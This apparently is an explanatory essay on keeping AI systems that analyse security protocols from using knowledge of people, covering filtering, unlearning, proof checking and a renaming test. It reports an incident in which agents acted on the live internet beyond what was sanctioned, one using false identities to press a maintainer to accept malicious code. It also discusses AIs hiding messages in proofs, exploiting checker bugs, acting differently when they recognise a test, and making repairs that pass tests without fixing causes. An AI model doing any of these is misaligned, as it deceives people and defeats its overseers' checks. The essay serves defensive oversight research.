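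MASTA worked without human help during the test and took about 21 minutes per task. But Xiao and colleagues had written the protocol descriptions for the test, given the agents a template for the properties, and chosen only protocols that Tamarin could analyse automatically within ten minutes. Some of the original models are public, so the language models may have seen them in training. Xiao and colleagues did not measure how much this affected the scores.

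Other researchers keep experts involved. In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a structured draft that people can check before software turns it into a Tamarin model. They say that language models' translations are hard to trust without such checks.

In *AutoTam* (2026), an engineer writes the protocol in a small programming language and software extracts a Tamarin model from the working code, using a method proven sound, so no prose has to be translated. The case studies include WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. A mind-blind AI could use such a tool, but someone would still have to state the security properties, and knowing what people want from a protocol is most useful for that step.

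### What models infer about people

Psychologists test whether someone understands beliefs by asking about a person who is mistaken. For example, Alice puts her keys in a drawer, Bob moves them while she is out, and the person being tested is asked where Alice will look. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of this kind. GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless, apparently because it avoided committing to an answer even when it could work out what the speaker didn't know.

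Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found that small changes to the tests could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In one story, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. Its right answers to the standard tests may therefore have come partly from familiar wording.

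Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments are more recent, but the AIs' advantage there seems to have come largely from making more factual claims, which doesn't require working out what each listener believes.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a technical security test in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In one of those runs, an agent used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, though AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and misconfigured the task in some runs.

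### Removing the knowledge

Setting a model a technical task therefore doesn't stop it from using what it has learned about people. Designers could try to leave that knowledge out of its training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this with a different subject, removing documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon and training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The filtered models learned little about that subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They still had little knowledge of the subject after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about it.

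Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on medicine by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Both experiments removed a subject that takes up a limited part of the training data. Information about people is much harder to separate from the rest. A bug report describes what a user expected to happen, a comment in a program explains why a colleague wanted a change, and even a variable called `admin_password` suggests who is allowed to do what. A filter strict enough to remove all this would also remove much of the text that models learn to program from.

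O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. An AI with internet access could read about a software maintainer while working, even if its training data had never mentioned one, so its operators would also have to filter what it reads during a task.

Another approach, called unlearning, is to train a model normally and then remove the knowledge. This would cost much less than training a new model, but it often only hides the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others, even though the facts were chosen so that learning some would not reveal the rest. Unlearning might still be enough for a model that nobody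 retrains. But general knowledge of how people think is more spread out than a list of facts, so it would be harder to check that it is gone.

Training only on formal or computer-generated data would leave much less knowledge of people to remove. Trinh and colleagues (2024) trained AlphaGeometry, a small language model, from scratch on about 100 million computer-generated geometry proofs. It suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and an ordinary program works out what follows. Their paper, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, reports that the combined system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier method solved 10. This is close to what Hubinger proposed for an AI confined to technical subjects, though AlphaGeometry covers only one narrow field.

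Protocol analysis might suit the same approach. A program could generate random protocols, Tamarin could check them, and a model could learn from the results which proof steps tend to work. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* already applies reinforcement learning to Tamarin's proof search. A model trained this way would still need people or another program to turn a standard into formal rules. Diemunsch and colleagues had to read 528 pages of prose to do this for OPC UA, a protocol for industrial equipment.

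### Checking the output

Operators could instead put no limits on what the AI knows and accept only results that a simple program can verify. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, showed how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source if the program comes with a proof that it follows the safety rules. Because the computer checks the proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. In proof assistants such as Lean, a small core program similarly checks every step of a proof, no matter how a person or an AI found it.

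This removes much of the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in audits, because a persuasive explanation has no effect on a proof checker. An AI might look for a bug in the checker, but the checker is a small program, and experts can examine it much more thoroughly than they can examine a language model.

Tamarin's verdict is only as reliable as the model it receives. If a mistake in the rules prevents a protocol from ever starting, Tamarin will correctly prove that no run reveals the secret. After adding each rule, MASTA checks that an honest run is still possible. This catches a model that can't run, but not one that runs differently from the real protocol.

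The AI Cyber Challenge shows that the success of AI systems depends heavily on what a program can check. An input that crashes the software is good evidence of a flaw because anyone can run it and see the crash. Repairs are harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the planted flaws to repair and had experts examine the repairs that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the rejected repairs stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions without fixing the cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at edges. The two highest-placed teams in the contest did better, with 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong.

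Where automatic checks are incomplete, an expert has to judge whether a repair is right. The expert can be persuaded, so the audit problem arises again. A proof could replace the expert's judgement if someone had stated exactly what the program should do, but few programs have such a specification.

A correct proof can carry a hidden message. If an AI can choose among 1,024 valid proofs of the same theorem, its choice can encode 10 bits, which might be useful to another AI that reads the proof. Operators can prevent this by having the checker report only whether the proof is valid and then delete the proof. They can't discard a code repair this way, because they need the code.

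### Renaming the people and assets

Operators can also test whether information about people affects an AI's results. They give it two versions of a formal problem that differ only in the names of the people and assets, and compare the answers. For example, one version of a login protocol might involve a nurse, a pharmacy, a dismissed employee and a patient's record, and the other might call them P1, P2, P3 and D1. The messages, the attacker's powers and the security property stay the same.

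Let F be the formal problem, n the names and M(F, n) the AI's answer. If r replaces each name with its new one, the answer should satisfy

r(M(F, n)) = M(F, r(n))

Renaming the people in the question should change only their names in the answer. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so for them only the probabilities of corresponding answers need to match. The AI should be as likely to find an attack by the dismissed employee in one version as it is to find the same attack by P3 in the other.

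The renaming test is related to noninterference, a definition of security that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To check this, an analyst deletes the first group's commands from a record of the system's use and works out whether the second group would have seen anything different. In the renaming test, the names correspond to the first group's commands, and the AI's answer corresponds to what the second group sees.

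If changing the names in a protocol changes an AI's answer, that doesn't prove the AI used a model of people. It may have recognised a famous protocol from its usual names, or the new names may have been harder for it to process. A better experiment would use newly invented protocols and two sets of meaningless names. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in 80% of runs with one meaningless set, 79% with the other and 60% with the hospital names. The similar results for the meaningless sets suggest that the lower rate with the hospital names comes from what those names mean.

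Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a related test in *GSM-Symbolic*, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. The language models they tested gave noticeably different results on versions of the same problem, and changing numbers affected them more than changing names. The renaming test isn't one of MASTA's five measures, and it is unclear whether anyone has run it on an AI that analyses security protocols. Xiao and colleagues' scoring ignores variable names, so an answer doesn't lose marks for using different ones, but it doesn't test whether the AI would have answered differently if given different names.

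The test would miss any knowledge of people that affects every version equally. If an AI writes all its reports in a style that inspectors tend to approve, renaming the nurse won't change the style. This gap is serious because the audit argument is about exactly that kind of influence. The fixed part of the problem can also reveal that people are involved. A protocol that sends a six-digit code and allows three attempts is probably for people logging in, whatever names it uses, so the AI could still apply what it knows about how people behave.

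The test could also miss rare effects. If the names changed the answer in only 1% of cases, a test of 300 pairs would have about a 5% chance of finding no difference. An AI that recognised the test could ignore the names until the test was over. The test compares only answers, so it can't detect a simulated person inside the AI that doesn't affect its answers.

Operators who are worried only about the names can replace them with random labels, as they could for the hospital's list of assets, and restore the names afterwards. They then don't need to rely on a test. However much the AI knows about people, the original names can't affect its answer unless it can find them some other way. For example, an AI with internet access might find the same protocol in a public repository with the hospital's name on it.
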